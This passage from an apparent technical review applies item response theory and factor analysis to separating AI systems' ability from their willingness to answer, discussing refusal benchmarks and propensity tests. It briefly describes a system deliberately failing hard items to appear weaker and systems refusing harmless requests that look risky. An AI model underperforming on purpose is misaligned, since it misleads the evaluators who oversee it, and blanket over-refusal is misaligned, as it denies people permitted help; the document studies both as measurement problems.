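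Bacci and Bartolucci conclude that penalising a blank is reasonable on those 14 items, because a blank there is a sign of low ability. On the other items, they found that leaving a blank depended only weakly on ability. A single correlation could not show this difference between items. On an AI benchmark, the same analysis could show, for instance, whether declining was a sign of low ability on hard mathematics items but not on items about pathogens.

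Bacci and Bartolucci estimated that 28% of students were in the top ability class when they modelled the blanks, and 19% when they ignored them. Ignoring the blanks also made the estimates of item difficulty less precise. But they still assume latent ignorability, since their model links blanks to a student's general ability and not to whether that student would have got the particular item wrong.

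### Items a system never reaches

Some items have no answer because the test-taker ran out of time. *Modeling Omitted and Not-Reached Items in IRT Models* (Rose, von Davier and Nagengast, 2016) shows that these need different treatment from skipped items. A student who skips item 12 may still answer item 13, but one who runs out of time at item 12 leaves every later item blank too. The blanks at the end of a test therefore depend on one another even when θ and ξ are fixed, which violates the independence assumption that lets the likelihood be written as a product.

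Guo and Xu (2019), in *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items*, handle this by making the chance of a missing answer rise with the number of answers already missing. They also include a term, much like δ above, that makes an answer less likely to be missing if it would have been right. Since 2015, PISA has taken a simpler approach. It no longer scores unreached items as wrong, and it uses the share of items a student did not reach as a separate predictor of ability.

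AI systems usually receive each benchmark item in a fresh session, so leaving one item unanswered does not cause the next to go unanswered. Missing answers do become linked when a system uses up its budget of time or text partway through a chain of subtasks, or when an evaluator's run stops early. Coding the remaining subtasks as declined would lower the estimate of ξ for a reason unrelated to willingness.

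### Non-attempts that look like wrong answers

All of these models require data on which items a system tried, and the matrix lacks that data for hidden non-attempts such as System C's avoidable errors.

One remedy is to use a sign of effort other than the answer itself. Analysts of school tests often use response time, since a student who answers a long question in two seconds has probably not read it. *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* recodes answers that show no effort as missing and fits a two-part model in which ξ is the tendency to make an effort. The length of an AI system's reasoning could serve the same purpose, but a system can also reason at length before deliberately giving a wrong answer.

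Without such a sign, the analyst has to rely on the shape of the success curve. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor g to the 2PL, because even a system with no relevant knowledge will sometimes guess right:

P(correct) = g + (1 − g) × σ(α(θ − b))

On a four-option item with random guessing, g is 0.25. The four-parameter model (4PL) adds a ceiling u as well:

P(correct) = g + (u − g) × σ(α(θ − b))

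A ceiling below 1 means even a very able system sometimes fails. In the usual 4PL, the ceiling, u, is a property of the item, and a wrong answer key could lower it just as unwillingness could. To represent willingness, the ceiling has to be a property of the system instead.

If a system attempts each item with a constant probability of 0.8 and its non-attempts are always scored as wrong, its success rate is 0.8 × σ(α(θ − b)). The table compares such a system at ability θ = 1 with a system at θ = 0.6 that attempts every item. All items have discrimination α = 1.

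| Difficulty of the item | Willingness 0.8, ability 1 | Willingness 1, ability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| −3 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| −1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The two systems have almost the same success rates on hard items but very different ones on easy items. As the items get easier, the first system's success rate levels off at 0.80, which is its willingness. The analyst can then divide its other success rates by 0.80. At difficulty 1, this gives 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50, which is the correct rate for a system with an ability of 1.

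If the items are multiple-choice and a model picks at random when it doesn't attempt one, its success rate on easy items is instead w + (1 − w)g, where w is willingness and g is the chance of guessing correctly. With four options and a willingness of 0.8, the rate is 0.85. Subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.75 recovers the 0.8.

Reading willingness from easy items in this way requires several assumptions:

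- The system would certainly solve the easiest items if it tried, and the evaluator has grounds for believing this that do not depend on the system's own score.
- It is just as likely to try an easy item as a hard one.
- The success rate of a non-attempt is known, whether that is zero or the rate for a random guess.
- Nothing else causes failures on easy items, such as careless slips, wrong answer keys or a grader that misreads the format of the answer.

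The second assumption is the most doubtful. A system that holds back to appear weaker could answer every easy item correctly and fail only the harder ones. If System C's 24 avoidable errors fell on the hardest of the 80 items it could solve, it would still get every easy item right. The analyst would estimate its willingness at 1 and mistake it for a weaker system. Content-based refusals also cluster on certain topics, so a willingness of 1 on easy arithmetic is weak evidence that a system will attempt questions on toxins.

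Mixture models extend the same idea to single answers. They treat each response as coming from one of two processes, one with effort and one without, and estimate the probability of each. For the system with a willingness of 0.8 and an ability of 1, a wrong answer at difficulty −3 is a non-attempt with probability 0.2 / 0.214, or 93%, because attempts at such easy items rarely fail. At difficulty 3, the probability is only 22%. Even when the assumptions hold, the model is of little use for identifying non-attempts on hard items, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

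### What each model assumes

The models differ mainly in the assumption they use to separate willingness from ability. They all also assume that the logistic curves have the right shape.

| Model | What it needs in the data | Assumption that does the separating |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part model (Holman and Glas) | A code for declined items | Every answer is a real attempt; for given θ and ξ, declining does not depend on whether the answer would be right |
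| Mislevy–Wu model | A code for declined items | Every answer is a real attempt; the assumed curves and distribution are accurate enough to estimate δ |
| Tree with willingness first | Separate codes for refusals and abstentions | The steps occur in the stated order; each depends only on its own latent variable |
| Tree with knowledge first (Kreitchmann and colleagues) | A code for declined items, and the option chosen | A system declines only items it does not know |
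| Latent classes (Bacci and Bartolucci) | A code for declined items, and background facts about respondents | A few classes are enough; ability and tendency to answer are independent once the background facts are known |
| Omitted and unreached items (Guo and Xu) | The order of the items | The number of earlier missing answers captures the effect of running out of time |
| Effort indicator | An outside sign of effort | The sign correctly distinguishes attempts from non-attempts |
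| Ceiling or mixture | Only right and wrong answers, with some very easy items | Willingness is the same on easy and hard items; non-attempts have a known success rate |

### Uses on AI systems

Researchers have rarely used these models to evaluate AI systems. Two published studies each fit one model to whether AI systems respond and another to their responses, but neither study measures ability. No published study appears to estimate ability (θ) and willingness to attempt items (ξ) jointly from AI systems' benchmark results.

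The first example, *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025), measures the political leaning of six systems: ChatGPT 3.5, a small Llama system, and a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each that the researchers trained. The researchers gave each system 105 political statements and used another AI system to code each reply as a degree of agreement or as "prefer not to answer". A 2PL model describes which statements a system avoids, and a second IRT model, for ordered categories, places the remaining replies on a scale from left to right.

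ChatGPT avoided 93% of the statements and the original Llama system 55%, while the four retrained versions avoided between 0.4% and 13%. Wachter and colleagues conclude that standard systems mostly avoid taking political positions, and that earlier tests overstated their bias by forcing them to choose. Separating the two steps was useful here. But because the researchers fitted the two models independently, the avoided statements contribute nothing to the estimate of a system's leaning, and ChatGPT's estimated position is based only on the 7% of statements it answered. The 630 rows also come from just six systems, each run 105 times, so they are far less informative than data from 630 different systems would be.

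*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) adapts the Implicit Association Test, which measures how strongly people link concepts such as gender and career. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted words into pairs of categories that either matched a stereotype or went against it. One logistic regression estimates the probability of a valid reply, and a second estimates the probability that a valid reply follows the sorting rule. Both regressions allow for differences between words, but neither includes a latent trait for the language models.

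The systems gave valid replies more than 98% of the time, so the first stage had little to correct. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the rule 8.6 percentage points less often when the career pairings went against the stereotype, and GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Invalid replies were too rare to produce a gap of 8.6 points. The study therefore demonstrates the method more than it tests whether the method works when systems decline often.

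*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) models only the decision to try. The systems it tested answered 1,000 four-option questions, then were given the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. A logistic model predicts abstention from the system's confidence and the question's difficulty. This replaces a single general willingness trait, ξ, with a measured cause that varies from question to question, which suits abstention better.

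Most IRT work on AI systems still uses one latent variable and no term for declining. For example, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) fits a single 2PL to both right-or-wrong answers and the probabilities that a system assigns to the correct option on a multiple-choice benchmark. A system can decline when it writes an answer, but not when it is scored on probabilities, because these add up to 1 across the options. Takayama and Shimizu found systematic shifts in estimated ability between the two kinds of results, and differences in how often systems decline could contribute to them. They define ability as performance under a particular evaluation protocol, so a system that declines more often under one protocol has, by definition, less ability there.

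## What factor analysis finds in capability and safety scores

Factor analysis needs only scores, not the record of which items a system declined that the two-part model and similar models require, so researchers can apply it to any large table of published results. It also leaves open how many latent variables there are and what they represent. If AI systems differ in willingness and the differences affect several scores, willingness could in principle appear as one of the factors.

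### The factor model and its rotations

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic model as:

x = Lf + e

For one system, x is the list of its scores, f its values on the factors, L the table of loadings, and e the errors specific to each score. With two factors, and scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the score on a single test is:

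x = l₁f₁ + l₂f₂ + e

Nobody observes f₁ or f₂, so the analyst estimates the loadings from the correlations between tests. If the factors are uncorrelated, the model predicts this correlation between tests j and k:

r = l₁ⱼl₁ₖ + l₂ⱼl₂ₖ

When the factors are uncorrelated, a test's squared loadings add up to the share of its variance that the factors explain. Most studies report the average of these shares across all tests as the "variance explained".

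Adding factors never makes the fit worse, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. A common one is Horn's parallel analysis, which breaks the correlation table into dimensions and keeps each one only if the variance it accounts for (its eigenvalue) is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue in random data of the same size. Other rules use measures of fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which all the scores are unrelated, and analysts usually look for at least 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, and values below 0.06 count as a close fit.

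Settling the number of factors doesn't identify the loadings. The table gives three sets of loadings for five imaginary tests on which refusals count as wrong answers. The two factors are uncorrelated in sets A and B and have a correlation of 0.8 in set C.

| Test | A: ability | A: willingness | B: general skill | B: formal skill | C: ordinary skill | C: hazardous-topic skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
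| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Coding | 0.70 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Toxicology | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Hacking | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Virology | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

All three sets predict the same correlation for every pair of tests and explain 52% of the total variance. For mathematics and toxicology, A gives 0.80 × 0.64 = 0.51, B gives 0.64 × 0.80 = 0.51, and C gives 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.51. Statisticians call the move from one set to another a rotation because it turns the axes on which they plot the tests. Rotation is possible with any number of tests and systems.

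An analyst who saw only A would probably conclude that the three sensitive tests depend on willingness as well as ability. In B, the sensitive tests measure general skill alone, and the extra factor belongs to mathematics and coding. C shows two related skills and no sign of willingness. All three accounts fit the scores equally well, so "willingness" is a name the analyst gives to a column. Software usually picks a rotation by a simplicity rule. The popular oblimin method, which allows factors to correlate and aims for one large loading per test, would produce C here.

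Kearns distinguishes this exploratory analysis, which estimates every loading freely, from confirmatory analysis, in which the researcher sets some loadings to zero in advance. If the researcher assumes that willingness has no effect on mathematics or coding scores and is uncorrelated with ability, only A remains, apart from reversals of sign. Those two assumptions separate willingness from ability, and the researcher needs grounds for them from outside the table.

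Even then, the second factor in A could be something other than willingness. In *BioTIER*, a benchmark of refusals in biology, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers remove the most dangerous topics from training data and also have their systems refuse questions about them. Both measures would reduce the same scores, the first by lowering ability and the second by lowering willingness. If only some developers took these precautions, the factor for hazardous topics would mix ability with willingness.

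### The general factor in capability scores

Analyses of capability benchmarks mostly find one large factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the results of 156 systems on ten benchmarks of science, mathematics, coding, tool use and similar skills. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, so the factor accounts for 59% of the variance between systems on the first and 89% on the second. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret the factor as general capability.

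Earlier studies, which Kearns reviews, found similar results, but the details were less consistent. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the results of 29 systems, though the model's fit fell short of the usual standards. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac tried to fit factors from a theory of human intelligence to the results of 591 systems but could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on a model in which one factor loaded on every test and explained 66% of the variance. That year Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, a related method with no error term for each test, and found that the first component explained about 80% of the variance across 77 systems.

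Kearns suspected that the general factor largely reflected system size, and tested this on 4,395 open systems and 19 reasoning tasks. An ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the factors jointly explained. Kearns then transformed the scores to allow for the S-shaped relation between ability and accuracy, and added each system's size as a predictor of its factor values. This analysis produced two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the explained variance, and a third with 14%. But the transformed scores produced almost the same split without the size term (41%, 37% and 14%), so most of the drop in the general factor's dominance seems to come from transforming the scores.

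### How willingness disappears from capability data

None of these studies reports a willingness factor, but this is only weak evidence that willingness doesn't matter. Factor analysis relies on correlations in how systems differ, so it can't detect willingness if every system attempts every item. Kearns's data come close to this case because the evaluation software scored the probabilities of the multiple-choice letters, which left systems no way to decline.

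A habit that all systems share also doesn't show up in factor analysis. If every system refused the same 30% of toxicology questions, the average score would fall, but the refusals would not distinguish one system from another.

Willingness that does vary can still merge with ability. Suppose each of ten benchmarks has a loading of 0.6 on ability and 0.4 on willingness, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then:

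r = 0.6² + 0.4² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.76

A single factor with a loading of 0.87 on every benchmark reproduces this table exactly and explains 76% of the variance, almost the same as in Haznitrama and colleagues' data. Their factor may contain no willingness, but its size is not evidence of that. Here, ability and willingness merge into one factor because every benchmark depends on them in the same proportion, so comparing benchmarks cannot separate them.

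When the proportions differ, a strong correlation between the two quantities has nearly the same effect. For example, a toxicology test might have loadings of 0.5 on ability and 0.4 on willingness, with ability and willingness correlated at 0.9 across systems. Only the part of willingness that is unrelated to ability can form a separate factor. Its loading is 0.4 × √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.17, which accounts for 3% of the variance in the test. The rest of willingness raises the loading on the ability factor from 0.5 to 0.86. An analyst would easily miss the small factor and overestimate how well the test measures ability.

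### Eight safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks are a more promising place to look, because they contain requests that some systems refuse and others fulfil. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) published the largest study of this kind, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected one response per item from up to 192 systems on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. A response scored 1 if it was the kind the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one or telling the truth. They removed 188 items that were unscored or had the same result for every system.

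Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first fitted a separate 2PL model to each benchmark, which gave every system eight values of θ. They then ran a factor analysis on these values for the 134 systems with a valid score on every item. Here θ is a system's tendency to behave in the way the benchmark rewards, so on a test of harmful requests, a high θ means low willingness to attempt them.

One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Only the three-factor model passed the usual threshold for the CFI, at 0.97 against 0.88 for two factors. After an oblimin rotation, the benchmarks fell into these groups:

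| Factor, as named in the study | Benchmark | What it tests | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Harmful requests | AI judge |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests | AI judge trained for the task |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Harmful requests | AI judge |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless requests that look harmful | AI judge |
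| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | Text-similarity measure |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Harmful requests | Phrase matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Harm in health contexts | Phrase matching |

The opposite loading of OR-Bench-Hard is the most informative result about willingness. Its correlation with the tests of harmful requests was between −0.67 and −0.77, as one would expect if systems differ mainly in how readily they refuse anything that looks risky. If they differed mainly in how well they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the better systems would do well on both kinds of test and the correlation would be positive. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a developer can therefore raise a system's average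 safety score by making it refuse more of everything.

Averaging HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard cancels part of what they measure, because scores on the first two rise with strictness while scores on the third fall. The researchers chose 25 items for each system and used them to predict its rank on this average. The predicted and actual ranks had a correlation of 0.79, or 0.96 when the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging.

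The other two factors are harder to interpret. Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests, but only three of those five load on refusal strictness. Do-Not-Answer loads on "truthfulness" and AdvBench on "contextual harm", although AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests. Only AdvBench and Health-ORSC are scored by phrase matching, so their shared factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the loadings, not as validated traits.

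The third factor is uncertain. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two, and no solution fit closely by RMSEA. As a check, a multidimensional IRT model was fitted directly to 5,055 items, without assigning them to benchmarks. Adding a second dimension improved the log-likelihood for systems left out of the fitting by 14,718, a third by a further 6,794 and a fourth by a further 2,286. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters, was best with two dimensions. At least two dimensions therefore seem secure, and the contrast between harm refusal and over-refusal appeared even in the one-dimensional fit.

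The choice of AI judge is another source of doubt about these scores. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of refusals, compared the scores given by two AI judges. Their scores for how often systems refused harmless requests had a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for compliance with harmful requests had a correlation of only 0.36, because the judges disagreed about borderline replies. The choice of judge can therefore affect scores on the tests of harmful requests more than scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which uses harmless ones.

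In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found something closer to a single trait. They tested 61 configurations of systems from five families on MultiJail, a benchmark of harmful prompts in ten languages. The first eigenvalue was 7.4 times the second, well above their threshold of 3 for treating the data as one-dimensional. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.3, which they call borderline. This does not contradict the eight-benchmark study, because MultiJail rewards refusal on every prompt and has no separate test of harmless requests or truthfulness. Many of the configurations were the same system at different randomness settings, so they were less varied than their number suggests.

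Zhang and colleagues also simulated data from a single known factor. The first component explained only 24% of the variance with one response per prompt, but 73% with ten. A low percentage can therefore result from random variation in responses as well as from several traits, so percentages from studies with different designs are not directly comparable.

### An audit of HarmBench

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether one benchmark of harmful requests measures a single trait. They began with four datasets from HELM Safety, a Stanford test suite. On three of them, systems passed an average of 92% to 94% of items, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. They analysed 81 systems and 398 items, and counted a response as a pass only if two AI judges both gave it a perfect safety score.

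HarmBench contains direct harmful requests (199 items), requests inside a longer context (99) and requests to reproduce copyrighted text (100). Stewart and colleagues fitted a model with one factor for each of these categories, specifying in advance that each item loads only on its category's factor. They also fitted a version with seven factors, one for each type of harm, and exploratory models in which every item could load on every factor. They note that rotation makes the exploratory factors ambiguous, and they used those models mainly to test whether one factor was enough.

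The models were compared by fitting each one to 80% of the responses and measuring how well it predicted the other 20%, over five different splits. The main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a model gave to the response that occurred. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.693.

| Model | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|
| One dimension, 2PL | 0.470 |
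| One dimension, 1PL | 0.330 |
| One dimension, 3PL | 0.322 |
| Two to ten free dimensions, 2PL | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three fixed factors, 2PL | 0.258 |
| Seven fixed factors, 2PL | 0.255 |

The best one-dimensional model gave the observed responses a typical probability of about 72%, compared with 77% for the model with three fixed factors. The three-factor model did better in all five splits. It also did better than exploratory models with far more parameters, presumably because its fixed loadings made it less likely to fit noise. The one-dimensional 2PL did much worse than the 1PL. Since the 1PL is a special case of the 2PL, this suggests that 81 systems were too few to estimate the 2PL's extra parameters well.

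The factor for direct requests correlated at 0.79 with the factor for requests in context. The copyright factor correlated less closely with these two, at 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest this is because whether a system reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. A system that never learned a song's lyrics cannot reproduce them, so it can pass the item without any disposition to refuse. The "harmful refusal" score therefore partly reflects ability, with less ability giving a better score.

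After removing the copyright items, Stewart and colleagues compared a one-factor model with a two-factor model that separated direct requests from requests in context. The two-factor model again predicted better in all five splits, with an average log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293, so copyright did not explain the whole result. However, they used the 2PL as the one-factor model because it is a special case of the two-factor model. On the full benchmark, the one-dimensional 2PL had done much worse than the 1PL and 3PL, so the evidence for two kinds of refusal is weaker than the evidence for a separate copyright factor.

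The audit's other test looked for differences between developers. If refusal is one trait, two systems with the same level of it should be equally likely to pass any given item, no matter who built them. Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI systems and 11 Anthropic systems into three bands by estimated refusal, then compared the two groups' odds of passing each item within each band. Psychometricians call a gap between matched groups differential item functioning. The researchers simulated 5,000 tables in which gaps arose by chance alone, and flagged only items whose gap was larger than almost any in the simulations.

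When systems were matched on a single refusal score, 13 items showed a gap. Matching them separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests reduced this to one item, and matching on seven types of harm left two, both about cybercrime. A second method flagged slightly more items but showed a similar pattern. Comparing closed systems with open ones flagged no items, although their average pass rates were 78% and 51%, because the method compares only systems with similar overall refusal.

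One explanation is that the single score mixed several behaviours, and systems from the two developers reached the same total in different ways. But the narrower scores come from the same items being tested, so they can also absorb real differences between developers. Stewart and colleagues do not claim to have ruled them out. They add that systems from one developer share training methods and so are not independent, that the two AI judges may be biased, and that HarmBench's original scoring method might give a different structure.

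### Refusing a question and not knowing the answer

Refusal behaves like a trait in these studies. Systems that refuse more on one test of harmful requests usually refuse more on another, and they also tend to refuse more of the harmless requests that look harmful. But a single value for willingness is an approximation, because strictness varies with the kind of request and benchmark scores also reflect memorisation and scoring methods.

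These findings concern willingness, not ability. Marshall and colleagues likewise separate refusal tests, which measure whether a system responds, from knowledge tests. Zhang and colleagues checked for one kind of inability that could look like refusal, which is failure to understand the prompt. They had an AI grader read the safe replies of xAI's Grok systems. The grader put the rate of incomprehension at 2.2%, and correcting for it changed the rate of unsafe responses by less than one percentage point. The check used the wording of the replies, not the factor analysis, and did not show whether a system that understood and refused a request could have carried it out.

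The difficulty remains even if an evaluator scores the same hazardous question in both ways, once for correctness and once for refusal:

| What is true of the system | Score for correctness | Score for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer and gives it | Right | Unsafe |
| Knows the answer and refuses | Wrong | Safe |
| Does not know the answer and refuses | Wrong | Safe |
| Does not know the answer and gives a wrong one | Wrong | Depends on the judge |

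A system that knows the answer but refuses to give it gets the same capability and safety scores as one that refuses and doesn't know the answer. Coding refusals separately from wrong answers would change both systems' scores in the same way. Because factor analysis starts from these scores, it can't distinguish the two systems, whatever rotation or number of factors is chosen.

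## Measuring a tendency with items that require the right amount of it

Scores mix ability with willingness because most items require both. One way to avoid this is to write items so easy that ability hardly affects the result, and to vary how much of a tendency a system can have and still succeed. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues developed a statistical model for such items. It applies to many tendencies, including the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge, which is close to willingness.

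The 2PL curve always rises because more ability never lowers the chance of success. Too much or too little of a tendency can lower it. Suppose an item offers a choice of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless system would choose the third, and a slightly overcautious one would choose the first. On a scale of risk aversion where 0 is neutral, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give this item a lower limit of −3 and an upper limit of 1. A system is likely to succeed if its level of risk aversion lies between these limits.

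### The ideal band

Let τ be the system's level of the tendency, l and u the item's lower and upper limits, and a the slope. The basic model multiplies two logistic curves:

P(success) = σ(a(τ − l)) × σ(a(u − τ))

The first curve rises as τ passes the lower limit, and the second falls as τ passes the upper one. Their product peaks halfway between the limits. With limits of −1 and 1 and a slope of 1, a system with τ = 0 would succeed only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73), and closer limits would lower the peak further.

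This is a problem because a narrow band does not make an item hard for a neutral system. Suppose a system has to choose whichever of two pots holds more money, and the red pot holds $100. If the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red makes the system fail. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can prefer red much more strongly and still succeed. A neutral system should get both items right.

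Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore make two adjustments. They divide by the height of the peak, so that success is certain in the middle of the band, and they make the curves steeper when the band is narrow. With r as half the width of the band, the full model is:

P(success) = σ(a′(τ − l)) × σ(a′(u − τ)) / σ(a′r)²

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

For limits of −1 and 1, r is 1 and the adjusted slope a′ is 2.72. The table gives the chance of success before and after each adjustment.

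| Level of the tendency (τ) | Plain product | Divided by its peak | Divided by its peak, with steeper curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 or 1 (at a limit) | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| −2 or 2 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The second adjustment brings the probability of success at each limit close to one half, so each limit works like the difficulty parameter in the 2PL. With a slope of 1, this probability stays between 0.50 and 0.57 for bands of any width.

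The 2PL is a limiting case of this model. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve and the divisor both approach 1, and a′ approaches a. The model then reduces to σ(a(τ − l)), a 2PL with the lower limit as its difficulty. In this model, an ability is a tendency that a system cannot have too much of. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues call the model the 2x2PL because, in its general form, each of the two curves has its own limit and slope.

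With two limits per item, the model can distinguish an item that only a neutral system passes, which has a very narrow band, from one that the tendency does not affect, which has an infinitely wide band. A single ideal point per item would be simpler, but it would be 0 for both.

Once the limits are known, software estimates τ as the value that makes the system's right and wrong answers most probable. In a simulation with 1,000 items and a true level of −1.5, this estimate was −1.51. A simpler method, which picks the level whose surrounding bands have the highest success rate, gave −1.09.

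### Setting the limits with written rubrics

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues set the limits before any system answers, whereas most IRT work on AI estimates them from the results of many systems. They adapted a method that *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses to measure abilities.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one demand, such as logical reasoning, from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. A system's ability on each demand is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science knowledge was 4.3. The calculation uses only that system's results, so testing more systems does not change the result.

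Five people also rated a sample of the items and then agreed on a level for each. Across the 18 scales, the correlation between their agreed levels and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86. Zhou and colleagues note that the levels have no ground truth, so this is evidence that people and GPT-4o read the rubrics similarly, but it doesn't show that either is correct.

For tendencies, the rubrics describe seven levels from −3 to +3, and GPT-4.1 sets each item's lower and upper limits. It first identifies the option an unbiased system would choose. It then works downward from 0, judging at each level whether a system with that much bias would still choose this option more than half the time. The last level at which the system would is the lower limit. GPT-4.1 finds the upper limit the same way, working upward from 0.

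One item asks a researcher to choose between a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 and a 75.2% chance of $515, which is worth $387 on average. GPT-4.1 gave this item a band from −1 to +3. The lower limit is −1 because a mildly risk-seeking system would still take the $500, but a strongly risk-seeking one would gamble. The upper limit is +3, the end of the scale, because even the most cautious system would take the $500.

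This procedure tends to make the bands too narrow. The recorded limit is the last level with a success rate above one half, while the formula treats it as the point where the success rate falls to about one half. For the funding item, the success rate would cross one half between −1 and −2.

### What the easy items assume

The items for measuring tendencies are multiple-choice questions with three options. Two of the options are likely choices for systems with opposite biases. The third is irrelevant or clearly worse, so a strongly biased system should never choose it. Each tendency has about 350 items, all meant to be easy enough that ability does not limit success.

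In the earlier equation p = w × a, a is the chance of succeeding if the system tries. Easy items fix a at 1, so any failure must come from the tendency. The evaluator makes this identifying assumption when writing the items. A follow-up paper, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), builds it into the rubrics, which define an item's band as the levels of the tendency at which a system with no other biases or capability limits would be right at least half the time.

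The assumption that answers reflect only the tendency being measured can fail. A weak system might be unable to work out that a 75.2% chance of $515 is worth less than $500, and its errors would raise the model's estimate of its taste for risk. An evaluator could check for this by counting how often the system chooses the third option, since neither bias would lead it to do so. A second tendency could also affect the answer. For example, a cautious system might avoid a social event because it is risky, and so appear introverted.

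Measuring willingness to answer poses a further difficulty because an item counts as a success only if the system selects the correct option. A system so reluctant to answer that it selects nothing would therefore fail even the items where caution is correct.

### Tests with graded instructions

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve systems, including GPT-4o, o1 and open systems with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They measured four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond their knowledge. Each system answered the items once without special instructions and seven more times with instructions graded from −3 to +3. For example, the +2 instruction for risk was to take the safer option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value.

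If the method works, the measured level should rise with the instructed one. In 37 of the 48 combinations of system and tendency, the two correlated at 0.9 or higher. This is encouraging, but the instructions and the rubrics describe the levels in similar terms, such as "mild" and "strong". A high correlation therefore shows that a system followed a rule much like the one GPT-4.1 used to set the limits. It is weaker evidence about tendencies that nobody has described to the system.

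Eight of the eleven lower correlations were for seeking company. The lowest were 0.12 for Nemotron, 0.30 for Qwen 3-4B-Thinking, 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Gemma 3. In all four cases, the instruction to be extremely introverted (−3) produced a positive estimate, as if the system had become sociable. GPT-4o's estimate for that instruction was 1.44 with a standard error of 1.96, so the answers hardly determined its level. Without that run, GPT-4o's correlation would be 0.99. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe Nemotron and GPT-4o as resisting the instructions, but the estimates for each level suggest another explanation.

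The shape of the model may be responsible, because a failed item does not show whether the system was below the lower limit or above the upper one. If a system fails most items, both ends of the scale may fit its answers about equally well, and the software may return the wrong end. Nemotron's estimate at −3 was 2.74, with a standard error of only 0.14. But the usual standard error measures how quickly the fit worsens close to the estimate, so it can be small even if a distant value fits just as well.

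### Answering beyond one's knowledge

The fourth tendency is formally called ultracrepidarianism. A system with a positive level answers whether or not it knows enough, and one with a negative level holds back. At very negative levels, a system withholds answers it could give, like a system with low willingness (ξ) in the two-part model. In that model, raising ξ always raises the chance of a correct answer, but here declining is sometimes the correct response, so a system can also be too willing.

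In one item, a journalist asks an economist how an experimental medical technology will affect financial markets, a question outside the economist's field. The options are to give a confident analysis, to admit the lack of expertise and recommend specialists, or to talk about inflation instead. The second option is correct, and the band runs from −3 to +2, so only the most extreme tendency to answer leads to failure.

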